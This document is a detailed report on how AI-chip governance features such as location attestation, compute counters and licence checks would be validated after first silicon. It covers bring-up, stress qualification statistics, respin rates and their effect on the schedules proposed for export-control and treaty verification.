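# Post-silicon validation and security review of chip governance features built in a hurry

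## Chip governance features and the work left after first silicon

A chip governance feature is a function in or on an AI chip that reports, proves or limits how the chip is used. These chips are accelerators, the data-centre processors that train and run large AI models. Governance proposals focus on them because, unlike software, they cannot be copied. Governments want these features to catch smuggled chips, and some researchers want them to verify compliance with an international agreement on AI.

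Most of these features exist only as proposals. Before a state can rely on one, someone has to put it into silicon, get the first working samples back from the factory (first silicon), find out whether the feature works and look for ways around it. They then have to correct any problems, load secret keys into every chip, and test that the feature does not shut down the chips of customers who have broken no rule. All of this takes time, and a government in a hurry will want to shorten the process.

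The easiest feature to picture is a location check based on timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A slow network can only make the chip look further away than it is, and using several servers in different places narrows down the area. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the chip's private key as the main security problem, because another machine with a stolen key could answer in the chip's place.

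Compute metering counts the operations a chip performs, so that an inspector can tell whether a group of chips could have completed a training run above an agreed size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND analysis that says Nvidia's H100 chip already tracks its floating-point operations, memory accesses and power draw. But these counters were meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so they are poor evidence against an owner who wants to understate the count.

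A licence feature goes further and stops or slows the chip unless it holds a valid signed permission. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that scatters about 10,000 small blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Infobae reported in November 2026 that US congressman Bill Foster plans to propose a law next year requiring every advanced processor to verify its licence before going online.

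All of these features depend on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the code it is running. A reported location or operation count is of little use unless the recipient can tell that it came from a genuine chip with unaltered firmware.

### The parts underneath

When a chip powers on, it first runs its boot ROM, code that the factory fixes in the silicon and that normally can't be replaced. The boot ROM reads a row of fuses, which are switches that can be set only once. In a typical design, some of these fuses hold a fingerprint of the maker's public key. The boot ROM uses it to check the signature on the firmware, the replaceable software that runs the chip's internals, and starts the firmware only if the maker signed it. It also computes a fingerprint of the firmware. When a server later requests an attestation, the chip signs that fingerprint with its own private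 key, and the server compares the fingerprint with a list of expected values.

The root of trust is the small block of hardware and code that does the first checking and guards the private key. Every other security claim about the chip depends on this block being correct. If a fault in the boot ROM lets it accept firmware it should have rejected, the chip may go on producing valid signatures on false statements, and the remote server cannot detect this. A chipmaker can design its own root of trust or start from an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra.

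### From source code to the data centre

A chip begins as RTL (register-transfer level), source code that describes its digital logic. At this point the engineers can change anything. They test by simulation, but fully simulating one second of a large chip's operation can take weeks. Layout tools then turn the RTL into a pattern of transistors and wires, and the engineers send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils it uses to print each layer, and the first chips, called first silicon, arrive in the laboratory some months later.

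Engineers can run the real firmware at full speed on the real chip only after first silicon arrives. They can also measure some properties that are very important for security for the first time, including the quality of the chip's random numbers and how the chip behaves when someone disturbs its power supply. Fixing a logic fault at this stage requires a respin, which is a new manufacturing run with changed masks. Many projects need at least one respin.

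Once the maker is satisfied, volume production starts and each chip goes through provisioning. Factory equipment gives it its keys and certificates, blows its fuses and moves it into a life-cycle state in which it no longer offers the test and debug functions that the engineers relied on. Then it goes to a customer. What the maker can still put right depends on the part and on the date:

| Part | Before tape-out | First silicon | Production | Chips in the field |
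|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital logic, including counters and licence checks | Edit the RTL | Respin | Respin, for later chips only | No change |
| Boot ROM | Edit the code | Respin, unless the designers left room for a patch | Respin, for later chips only | Normally no change |
| One-time fuses | Change what each fuse means | Blow them on sample chips | One setting per chip | Only fuses still blank |
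| Firmware | Rewrite | Rewrite | Rewrite | Signed update, if the owner installs it |
| Chip's own key | Change the scheme | Use test keys | Load the real key | Withdraw the certificate; a fixed key stays |

The maker can fix a firmware mistake with an update, but a boot ROM mistake found after 100,000 chips have shipped stays in those chips for as long as they run. An update is also a less dependable fix for a governed chip than for an ordinary product, since the owner may prefer the old firmware precisely because of its fault. The maker therefore needs a way to make the chip refuse the old firmware, and this has to be built into the silicon from the start.

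### Why a treaty raises the standard

The owner of a commercial chip usually wants its security to work, as does a bank that rents a secured processor. But the owner of a chip with a governance feature may try to defeat it. Under a treaty, that owner may be a state with physical possession of the chip, good laboratories and years to work on it. Scher and Thiergart assume well-resourced states as the adversary throughout, and they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against them.

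The second difficulty is getting governments to trust the feature. Suppose an American company makes the chips and China operates them. Washington has to believe that the reported operation counts are true. Beijing has to believe that the feature reports only what the treaty allows and that nobody in America can use it to switch off a data centre. A commercial customer might take the maker's word on both points, but neither government would. Each will want its own experts to examine the design, and then some proof that the installed chips match it. The maker's internal review doesn't replace this work, much of which can't begin until there are chips to examine.

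Ansari argues that a chip need not be impossible to break into, as long as an inspector can see that somebody has interfered. He models this standard of tamper evidence on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The standard seems right for seals and enclosures, but it helps much less with a logic error in the root of trust, since an owner who exploits one from software leaves no broken seal. Protection against such errors depends almost entirely on the review before deployment.

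Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras at once, if the states concerned let them in. A government with that access would have less reason to rush out a chip feature before it has been properly reviewed.

### How long the proposals say it will take

The most specific published estimate comes from Aarne and colleagues. As Ansari reports it, leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years of development to fully implement on-chip metering, and sufficiently widespread deployment would take another 4 years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Ansari applies the same range to cryptographic proof of training and to enforcement built into hardware. He worries that the concentration of chip manufacturing in a few places, which makes these measures practicable, may not last much longer than that.

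These are forecasts about mechanisms that nobody has built. Ansari, whose ratings come from a literature review, classes metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. He cites Barnett and colleagues, who rate on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" for the same reason. Scher and Thiergart drew on the literature and on talks with experts, and they call their feasibility estimates rough. They expect the vast majority of the approaches they cover to need years of research and development before they can be used.

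They are more hopeful about one version of FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), in which a separate secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and supervises the chip. They think this version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, after which data centres could retrofit it to chips they already own. The schedule is probably short largely because a retrofit would not require a new tape-out of the AI chip itself.

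None of these figures gives a separate time for review after first silicon. The range from Aarne and colleagues has one block for development and one for deployment, and the work on finished samples could fall at the end of the first or the start of the second. The FlexHEG figure combines design and testing. The lack of a separate figure matters most at the short end of the range. Eighteen months of development would have to cover design, tape-out, fabrication, first tests and any respin, all before an outside laboratory started trying to break the feature. A planner who takes 18 months as the time until a state could trust the feature is probably misreading the figure.

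### Fleet Intelligence and the pressure for speed

The hurry comes mostly from export control. Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act, which Congress has yet to pass, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected in March that the Act's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

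The committee text of March 2026, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department one year from enactment, which is too short to take a new chip from RTL to deployment. It requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", and it allows on-site audits as well as software. A law on those terms will lead to inspections or to software on existing silicon.

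Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the second of these. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software that data-centre operators could use to monitor their own machines, and said in the same post that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. The software became generally available in May 2026. By early November, Nvidia was requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

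On 30 November Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. It said the requirement would cover more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). It gave no start date for the requirement, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and has disclosed no penalty for ignoring it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

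The customer installs a software agent on each server. As Nvidia describes the process, the agent can read the machine's state but not alter it, and it collects measurements that the GPU signs using certificates traceable to Nvidia's root of trust. Daily or on demand, an Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. This attestation works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, supports the monitoring but not attestation.

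Only about a year passed between the first announcement and the mandate, because the parts that take longest to develop, the root of trust and the keys, were already in the chips. That hardware lets the product prove a chip's identity and firmware, but not its location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says that a newly enrolled machine appears with its "compute zone" unassigned, and the operator then assigns it to a group that represents a data centre, a state or a country. Tom's Hardware has reported that Nvidia's tracking software can also estimate position from network delay, and Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip is in, according to Infobae. But Nvidia has not explained how an auditor would check the location, as TecnoAndroid observes. If the auditor has to rely on the operator's own entry, the signed part of the report would identify the chip,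 but a smuggler could enter a false location.

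## Bringing up the chip and validating its function

Fleet Intelligence runs on hardware that already worked, but work on a governance feature that needs new silicon starts earlier, when the first packaged chips reach the laboratory. Engineers first have to get a chip to run at all, a stage called bring-up. They then spend months checking that it meets its specification with real software and at every voltage and temperature it will operate at. The industry calls the whole period, from first silicon to the decision to start mass production, post-silicon validation.

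### From power-on to working links

Powering on a new chip is hard because if the chip doesn't start, its built-in debug circuits usually don't work either. According to *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* (Mishra, Morad and Ziv, 2017), engineers mount the chip on a special board that gives them control over many of its settings, and they turn off most of the complex features, including power management, security and the normal boot process. Finding a stripped-down configuration that powers on reliably takes from a few days to a week. The engineers then turn the features back on step by step, which can take several more weeks.

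This order delays testing of a governance feature, because signed boot, the root of trust and power management are among the parts enabled late. The team may wait a month or more after the chips arrive before it sees a first attestation.

The steps below roughly follow the order AMD recommends to customers who build systems around its Versal chips, with the boot stages of a new chip added.

| Step | What the engineers do | What can fail, and how it shows |
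|---|---|---|
| Power | Raise each supply in turn and measure voltage and current | A short circuit draws too much current; a missing supply leaves part of the chip dead |
| Clocks and reset | Check that each clock settles and that every block leaves reset | A block stuck in reset never answers; an unstable clock gives results that change from run to run |
| Test port | Read the chip's identity code, then write and read back registers | The code is missing or garbled |
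| Boot ROM | Let the chip run its first code and follow its progress markers | The chip stops at the same marker every time, or rejects good firmware |
| Firmware | Load the real firmware and restore power management and security | The chip hangs or restarts itself |
| Memory | Tune the timing, write patterns and read them back | Bit errors come and go with temperature |
| Links | Send test data to other chips at full rate | Error counts rise, or the link drops to a lower speed |

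Most of these faults are easy to notice because something stops working. But if the boot ROM accepts firmware it should reject, the chip still starts normally and passes every ordinary test. Engineers will see this fault only if they test the chip with bad signatures, wrong keys and incomplete files.

Few published figures cover the whole bring-up period. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Transforming Silicon Bring-Up*, Colin McKellar of the chip designer Imagination Technologies describes an older pattern of two months in the laboratory and then four with the software team. Companies now want to launch much sooner, so they try to debug their tests and software on emulators before the chip exists. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026), which announced the company's latest AI accelerator, AI models were running within days of the first packaged part arriving, and the time from first silicon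 to the first data-centre rack was less than half that of comparable programmes. Microsoft does not give the time in weeks or name the other programmes. Running a model also exercises only the ordinary path through a chip, so it would work just as well on a chip whose licence check never triggered.

### Faults that simulation cannot reach

Engineers find new faults in silicon mainly because the chip runs much faster than simulations of it. IBM's POWER8 server processor, the one industrial case that Mishra and colleagues describe in detail, ran more than a million times faster than the special-purpose machine on which IBM had simulated it. That machine needed more than 11 days to simulate one second of the chip's operation. Ordinary RTL simulation is even slower, and far too slow to boot an operating system.

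If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and counts each one in a 64-bit register, the register overflows after about five hours. An engineer can simulate the overflow by starting the counter close to its limit, but only if somebody has thought of that case. An overnight run on real silicon will reach the overflow even if nobody has.

Simulation also leaves out much of the physics. A real chip heats up, its supply voltage dips when many circuits switch together, and electrical noise can change a result. Simulation can also miss problems in how blocks designed by different teams interact. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, two blocks send messages to a third within one clock cycle of each other, when the third has a single free slot in its queue. The queue overflows and the system eventually crashes. Each block may be correct by itself, and the timing may be too rare to turn up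 in the short tests that simulation allows.

Locating such a fault is much harder on the chip than in a simulator, where engineers can look at almost any internal signal. On silicon they can see only about a hundred signals per run, drawn from candidates the designers had to choose before tape-out, without knowing what would go wrong. A small on-chip memory called a trace buffer records the selected signals. At 1 GHz, a buffer that holds 128 signals for 2,048 clock cycles covers about two microseconds.

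The POWER8 team often needed to look much further back than that. One of its main checks ran the same test several times and compared the final values in registers and memory. This caught some of the toughest faults, but the mismatch appeared millions or billions of cycles after the original error. The team first had to work out whether the cause was the design, a manufacturing defect, an electrical problem, a misconfigured machine or a mistake in the test program. Repeating the test on another core or chip helped them tell these causes apart. The engineers then tried to make the failure happen quickly enough to reproduce it on the slow simulation machine, where they could see everything.

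Finding the cause took about six days on average for the most serious POWER8 faults and about ten for the rest. One in ten of the medium-severity faults took 20 days or more. A hardware fix, unlike a software fix, needs new silicon, so the engineers had to find a workaround for each fault that let testing continue without hiding other faults.

Only about 1% of the faults found in POWER8 surfaced after first silicon, and half of those surfaced in the first three months. Mishra and colleagues consider finding half that early a very good result, since unstable hardware and the search for well-made samples took up much of the first two months. The other half matters more to a planner in a hurry, because IBM would have missed those faults if it had stopped testing after three months. IBM's team was also experienced and used tools that had already worked on earlier processors, while the first version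 of a governance feature will have no such history.

A root of trust makes the visibility problem worse. The debug circuits that let engineers see inside a chip can also expose its secret keys, so designers have a reason to restrict debug access around the blocks that hold them. Mishra and colleagues warn that too little debug access can make validation long or even intractable. The team may have the least visibility into the root of trust, on which every governance claim depends.

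### Voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation

Small manufacturing differences make transistor speed vary from chip to chip, and heat and low voltage also affect it. In electrical validation, engineers test a few sample chips across a range of voltages, temperatures and clock speeds to find the conditions in which they fail to meet their specification. They plot passes and failures on a grid of voltage against frequency, called a shmoo plot. A good chip has a wide margin between its normal operating point and the edge of the failing region.

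The top speed of a chip depends on its slowest signal path. To find that path, engineers may have to identify one weak transistor among billions, and the single clock cycle in which it was late during a test of millions of cycles. A typical sign of a slow path is a test that passes on a cool chip but fails on a hot one, or fails when the voltage drops slightly. Engineers probe the circuits with lasers and stretch or shrink individual clock periods until the failure moves.

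If the slow path runs through the circuit that computes signatures, most chips would attest correctly, but a few would produce bad signatures when hot. The remote server could not tell these signatures from forged ones, so a manufacturing variation would put the owner under suspicion. Makers usually want fewer than 50 defective parts per million before they start mass production, according to Mishra and colleagues. Even at that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would contain up to five defective ones.

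### Real workloads and the tests a governance feature adds

Once the chip is stable, engineers test it with the software and peripherals that customers will use. For a general-purpose chip, this can mean more than a dozen operating systems, over 100 peripherals and over 500 applications. An AI accelerator has fewer peripherals, but it has to work with successive versions of drivers and AI software and run jobs that keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. Many faults found at this stage are subtle, such as a data transfer that sometimes takes too long. Andy Gothard, director of marketing at the monitoring firm UltraSoC, told Semiconductor Engineering that some faults appear only in the finished system or after customers have installed it.

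A governance feature requires additional tests, mostly of how it behaves while something else on the chip is changing. For example, an accelerator switches off idle blocks to save energy, but a server may request an attestation at any time. The engineers therefore have to test a request in every power state and during every change between states, and a chip with six states has 30 possible changes. A slow reply is harder to spot than a missing one, and it can spoil a location check, because each extra millisecond the chip takes to wake adds 150 km to its apparent distance from the server.

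Engineers sometimes turn power management off while they debug, because a sleeping block can cut off the debug signals that pass through it. Mishra and colleagues point out that this limits how well engineers can test power management. A team that gets attestation working in that configuration has to repeat the tests with power management on. IBM provoked rare combinations of events in POWER8 by building in small circuits, called hardware irritators, that triggered internal events at random while the processor ran. Similar circuits could force a change of power state during an attestation, though the designers would have to include them before tape-out.

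Engineers need to test the counters with a workload whose operation count is known. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations, so they can repeat the multiplication a million times and compare the counter with the expected total. They have to keep the whole chip busy during the test, because a counter may record only one of two units that report in the same cycle. The total would also be too low if a block lost its count when it went to sleep.

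To test licence expiry, engineers can issue licences that last a few minutes and let them run out while the chip is idle, asleep, restarting or in the middle of a shared job. The shared job matters most commercially because large training runs often wait for their slowest chip, so one chip that stops early can hold up the rest.

A licence with an end date also needs a reliable clock. If the clock stops while the chip keeps running, the licence never expires, and if the clock jumps forward, a customer with a valid licence loses the use of the chip. Engineers have to stop, restart and shift the clock and compare each outcome with the specification, which must already define what the chip should do in each case. Petrie's design avoids this problem because its allowance runs down with computation rather than with time.

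Engineers need to test firmware updates by cutting the power at every stage. Afterwards the chip should start with either the old firmware or the new. The protection against old versions can prevent the chip from starting with either. If the chip raises its minimum permitted version before it has finished storing the new firmware, a power cut leaves it with an old version that it is no longer allowed to run and a new one that is incomplete.

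All of these tests need the firmware, power management and root of trust to work together, so they fall near the end of the schedule, where a team running late is probably most tempted to make cuts.

### The 1,000-hour stress test

More engineers and test boards can speed up much of the work described so far, but they help less with reliability qualification, in which the maker checks that its chips will survive years of use. The central test is high-temperature operating life. *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), a standard from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's main standards body, calls for 77 chips from each of three production lots. The maker runs all 231 at 125 °C or hotter and at their maximum supply voltage for 1,000 hours (just under 42 days), and none may fail.

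The heat makes the chips age faster. For many kinds of damage, engineers estimate the acceleration with the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1 / T_use − 1 / T_test)]

Here E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly a kind of damage responds to heat, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. JEDEC gives an example with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts and a chip that normally runs at 55 °C. The acceleration is 78.6, so the 1,000 hours are equivalent to about nine years of use. With an activation energy of 0.4 electronvolts, they are equivalent to only 1.4 years. Operating temperature matters as much. For a chip that normally runs at 85 °C, the 1,000 hours are equivalent to about 1.1 years of use, even at the higher activation energy.

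The sample size limits what a clean result can prove. If a fraction p of all chips would fail the test, the chance that 231 randomly chosen chips all pass is (1 − p)^231. For p = 1%, that chance is just under 10%, so after a clean result the maker can say with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of its chips would fail. But if the true figure were 0.5%, all 231 would still pass about 31% of the time, and a fleet of 100,000 would contain 500 chips that would fail the same stress test. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 2,300 chips.

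It is tempting to trade chips for time. In Chen (2023), in *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, a NASA engineer sets out the usual formula for the highest failure rate that is consistent with a clean test:

highest failure rate = −ln(1 − confidence) / (number of chips × hours)

For 231 chips, 1,000 hours and 90% confidence, this gives about ten failures per million chip-hours at the test temperature. The formula uses only the product of chips and hours, so 2,310 chips tested for 100 hours would give the same answer. But as Chen stresses, the formula assumes a constant failure rate, and failures from wear do not occur at a constant rate. If a layer of insulation starts to break down after 800 hours of stress, a 100-hour test will miss it however many chips the maker tests.

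Still, makers have some legitimate ways to shorten the default 42 days. JEDEC allows a higher voltage, which speeds up some kinds of damage further. It also accepts existing data from similar chips made by the same process, and it allows one lot instead of three for a new or redesigned chip in a family that has already qualified. For a single unique and expensive part, the maker may test a third of the usual number. But if none of 75 chips fails, that shows only that fewer than 3.1% would fail, at the same 90% confidence.

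The stress test can also run alongside functional validation, which takes longer, judging by POWER8, so the stress test delays the launch only if it starts late or fails. The samples have to come from the production site and go through the full production process, including the maker's own screening, so hand-picked prototypes would not qualify. If the maker starts early and then changes the design, it may have to repeat some of the tests.

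These figures are from the 2018 edition. A maker planning a schedule should use the current edition, JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (August 2025). Chen quotes the same combination of three lots, 77 chips and 1,000 hours from an edition older than 2018, so these figures have been stable in the past.

Some governance features would lengthen the programme. If a chip keeps its licence or its running count in flash memory, the 2018 standard adds up to 500 hours of repeated writing, followed by a storage test of up to 100 or 1,000 hours, depending on the temperature. The slower option takes about 62 days in all. The standard also covers soft errors, in which a stray particle flips a stored bit without damaging the chip. Such an error is usually harmless in a picture, but in a licence record it could stop the chip. A maker can test for soft errors with a particle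 beam, or run ordinary systems until they accumulate a million device-hours or ten errors.

The maker also has to include the governance feature in the electrical test that follows the stress. JEDEC counts a chip as failed if it no longer meets its specification. If the test program leaves out the licence check, a chip whose licence check no longer works will still pass.

Even a flawless qualification does not show whether a chip can resist a deliberate attacker. The statistics describe random failures among chips that run within set limits of voltage and temperature, whereas an attacker can choose conditions outside those limits and retry as often as necessary. A design mistake is also identical in every chip, so testing a larger sample does not improve the chance of finding it. All 231 chips could pass 1,000 hours at 125 °C even if their boot ROM accepted the wrong firmware.

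## Respins and errata

When validation finds a fault, the maker can pay for a respin or ship the chip and list the fault as an erratum. Commercial chipmakers do both. For a governance feature, a respin adds months of delay that a government in a hurry doesn't want, but shipping with the fault may let the chip's owner bypass the feature.

### How often the first silicon is good enough

The most widely quoted figures on respins come from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells chip design and verification software, runs every two years with Wilson Research Group. The survey asks engineers how many manufacturing runs, or spins, their project needed before production, and a project that needed only one counts as a first-silicon success. Harry Foster, who leads the survey for Siemens, put the historical share of such projects at around 30% in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success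 Plummets*. The share was 32% in the 2020 survey, according to Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, and 24% in 2022, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* gives 14.4% for 2024 and 5% for 2026.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Participants | Where Siemens found them |
|---|---|---|---|
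| 2020 | 32% | 1,492 | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 980 | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 597 | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | 604 | Sample provider |

The latest figure is based on few people. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 284 worked on FPGAs, which are chips whose logic can be reprogrammed after manufacture. The other 320 worked on chips with fixed logic (IC/ASIC projects in the survey's terms), and 5% of 320 is 16 engineers. If the 320 were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 8%, still well below 14.4%.

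But the sample may not be representative, and Siemens changed how it recruits. Up to 2022 it used industry lists, including the membership of its own training site. Since 2024 a sample provider has found participants and screened them for relevant experience, although Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2024 still describes a sample drawn from industry lists. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after the change as measurements of the same population. Some of the drop from 24% to 14.4% may therefore come from the new method. But the figure also fell from 32% to 24% before the change and from 14.4% to 5% after it, so the downward trend probably isn't just an effect of recruitment.

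The 2026 participants also lean towards processors, GPUs and AI accelerators. This makes the 5% less reliable for the whole industry, but probably more relevant to a governed AI chip. Size alone doesn't explain the failures. In the 2014 survey, 34% of the largest designs succeeded first time but only 27% of the smallest, according to Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015). Teams on small designs were less likely to use modern verification methods and had fewer verification engineers per designer. A government should therefore not assume that a governance block is safe to rush just because it takes up less than 1% of the chip.

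Siemens also has a commercial interest in the result. Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* that a Siemens manager called the 2024 figure "an astonishing and shocking drop" while promoting the company's new verification tools. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that the survey relies on respondents' accounts of their own projects, and that changes in the mix of projects and in what counts as success make differences between years hard to explain. Siemens itself says the study does not establish that AI acceleration, security requirements or any other single factor lowers the success rate.

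Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so a second spin isn't always a failure. The survey counts planned and unwelcome respins alike, which makes the 5% weak evidence about engineering quality but good evidence about schedules. A timetable for a new governed chip should include at least one respin from the start.

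### What sends a chip back to the factory

Logic and functional faults are the most common cause of respins in every recent edition of the Siemens survey. Security faults contributed to 10% of respins in 2020, the first year Siemens asked about them. Participants could name several causes, so the 10% includes respins that the maker would have needed anyway.

The 10% figure is probably too low for a governance feature. Only 54% of the fixed-logic projects in 2020 had security features that the team had to verify. If all the security faults arose in those projects, and those projects needed respins as often as the others, security contributed to about 10 / 0.54 = 18.5% of their respins. The survey also includes only faults that somebody found, so a chip that went into production with an undiscovered hole in its boot ROM would count as a success.

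In the later editions, Siemens saw fewer security faults in 2022, but Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that they were rising again in 2024. For 2026, Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes firmware, safety and security as more visible causes of respins. The firmware cases probably include faults in boot ROM code.

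Changes to the specification are another common source of functional faults. Part of a governance feature's specification will come from a law or treaty. Suppose negotiators decide after tape-out that a chip must count 8-bit operations as well as 16-bit ones. If the counter can't distinguish them, the engineers need a respin even though they made no mistake. A government can avoid this delay by settling such definitions before tape-out, or by asking the designers to put them in firmware.

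### Four ways to deal with a fault

The cheapest remedy is a firmware workaround, in which replaceable code keeps the chip from reaching the faulty case. For example, if a counter loses its total when a block goes to sleep, the firmware can save the total first. A workaround takes days or weeks and usually slows the chip a little. The maker can also switch the faulty function off with a fuse or a setting. That works for an optional accelerator that few customers use, but switching off a faulty licence check defeats the purpose of the governance feature.

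The other two remedies need the factory. A chip has its transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above them. Designers scatter spare logic gates among the transistors so that they can later fix a smaller fault by changing only the wiring. The factory can also set some wafers aside before it adds the metal, so a corrected chip doesn't have to start from bare silicon. A larger fault needs new transistors and therefore a full set of masks. By a common convention, a wiring change takes the chip from stepping A0 to A1, and a full redesign takes it to B0.

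Suppose a chip needs 80 masks and the factory completes one layer every 30 hours, so a full respin spends 100 days in the factory. A change to the wiring alone needs only 50 days there if the wiring starts halfway up and wafers are already waiting at that point. Suppose also that designing the correction, making the masks, packaging the chips and testing them again takes another 60 days in both cases. The full respin then takes 160 days and the wiring change takes 110.

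A mask set for a 3-nanometre process costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (September 2025). If a set of 80 masks cost $30 million and every mask cost the same, changing four would cost $1.5 million. Masks for the coarse upper wiring are cheaper than average, so a change confined to those layers would cost less. The delay may cost more than the masks. Siemens warns that a single respin can wipe out an entire product cycle.

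| Remedy | Time, partly on the assumptions above | Main cost | Can it correct a boot ROM fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware workaround | Days to weeks | Some speed | No, unless the designers built in a way to patch the ROM |
| Switch the function off | Days | The function | No, unless the fault is in an optional part of the ROM |
| Change the wiring | About 3½ months | A few masks | Yes, if a wiring layer holds the ROM's contents |
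| Full new mask set | About 5 months | Tens of millions of dollars at 3 nanometres | Yes |

Neither a firmware workaround nor disabling the faulty feature is much help with a boot ROM fault. By the time a workaround loads, the ROM may already have accepted the wrong code. The maker can't disable the whole ROM because the chip needs it to start. The maker may be able to disable an optional part, such as a recovery mode that loads firmware through a test port, by blowing a fuse, but only if the designers provided one.

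Some designers also reserve a small area of fuses for corrections, which the ROM reads early in boot. This can avoid a respin, but it gives reviewers another mechanism to check, because anyone who could write a false correction could change the most trusted code on the chip. It also can't fix a fault in code that runs before the ROM reads the correction.

Designers can make a later repair cheaper by storing the ROM's contents in a wiring layer, because correcting the ROM then takes only one or a few new masks. Designers must make this choice before tape-out, and the repair helps only chips that the factory hasn't finished.

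### The expected delay

To estimate how long respins will hold up a project, a planner needs the probability of each number of spins. If P(k) is the probability that a project needs k spins, then k − 1 of those spins are respins, and

expected delay = time per respin × Σ P(k) × (k − 1)

Suppose 5% of projects need one spin, 55% need two, 30% need three and 10% need four. The expected number of respins is then 0.55 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.45. If each respin takes five months, the expected delay is 7.25 months. Only the 5% comes from the survey. The other three shares are illustrative.

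If 95% of projects need at least one respin, as in the survey, and each respin takes five months, the expected delay is at least 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 months, whatever the other shares are. At the 2020 success rate of 32%, the minimum would be 3.4 months.

The average delay is a poor basis for a deadline because respins come in whole numbers. With the illustrative shares, a planner who allowed seven months would have enough time in 60% of cases, since the next possible delay after five months is ten. Ten months would be enough in 90% of cases, and the remaining 10% would take 15.

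A respin is much more likely to succeed than a first spin because it starts from a chip that mostly works. The engineers know which faults they have to correct, and they already have the tests that found them. On the illustrative shares, 55 of the 95 projects that fail the first time succeed on the second spin, a success rate of 58%. If every spin had an independent 5% chance of success, a project would need 20 spins on average, and the 19 respins would take almost eight years. About 70% of projects would still have no working chip after seven spins.

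The older surveys also suggest that the success rates for first and second spins vary separately. Siemens (2016) found that the first-spin rate was steady while the second-spin rate was getting worse. In the 2018 survey, Siemens found that the first-spin rate was getting worse while the second-spin rate was improving. If every spin had the same chance of success, the two rates would have changed together.

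Later spins also have risks. A fault that stops the chip from booting can hide all the faults that would appear after boot, so the team may not be able to test attestation properly until the second silicon. A correction can also introduce a new fault. A new governance feature faces both risks because engineers switch it on late in bring-up.

The order of the work also affects the number of respins. If the maker finishes functional testing, makes a respin and only then invites security reviewers, any fault they find in the fixed logic needs a second respin, which adds another five months. If the reviewers start on first silicon, the maker can correct functional and security faults in one respin. Some of the reviewers' work will be wasted because the early samples will be unstable, but this loses only a few weeks, much less time than a respin takes.

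Designers can instead put the governance block on a small, cheaper test chip first. Research teams have shown that frequent tape-outs are possible. Wang cites an account by Lee and colleagues of 11 tape-outs in five years for processors based on RISC-V, an open processor design. A test chip can reveal mistakes in the boot ROM and the licence logic before they reach an expensive accelerator. It can't show how the block behaves next to thousands of busy arithmetic units that share its power supply, so the full chip still needs its own tests.

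### What has to be tested again after a respin

A maker that has lost five months will want to reuse as many of its old test results as possible. Wang proposes a method for deciding which still hold. The team draws a graph that links each test result to the parts of the design it depends on. When a part changes, the team discards every result linked to it, directly or indirectly. The remaining results are safe to reuse only if the graph is complete. Wang illustrates the method with a synthetic example and has not tried it on silicon, but the principle is useful to anyone reviewing a respin.

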